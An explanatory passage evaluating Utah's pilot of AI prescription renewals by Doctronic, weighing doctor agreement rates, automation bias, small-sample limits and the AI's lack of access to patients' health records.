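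In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and the doctors would oppose about 65 of them. Without review, those patients would have received their drugs. The 9% disagreement rate isn't an error rate, because some of the disagreements may have been trivial and the doctors may have been wrong in others.

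The agreement rate may also overstate the AI's performance. The doctors worked with Doctronic, the sample was small, and people who see a recommendation before deciding tend to accept it. Utah's AI office has started an independent review. In Doctronic's earlier study, its system chose a treatment plan in line with the clinician's in 99% of urgent-care cases (Managed Healthcare Executive (2026)), but that study tested a different task and provides little evidence about renewals.

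Reviewing 250 patients can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. Even if the doctors found no dangerous renewals, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%.

The AI may also lack information. In May, Utah's AI office considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026)). It compared the benefits with the information clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. Suppose a patient takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium, and doesn't know that a hospital test last week found a dangerously high potassium level. An AI that relies on the patient's answers could renew the drug, and so could a doctor without the record. The comparison with ordinary practice is therefore fair, but it is a weak reason to leave out a test result that would change the decision.

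Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah said the state's pilot of AI prescription renewals had blindsided them. Before letting the AI act alone, the state could have independent doctors decide a sample of requests without seeing the AI's recommendations, then publish every disagreement and the reason for it.
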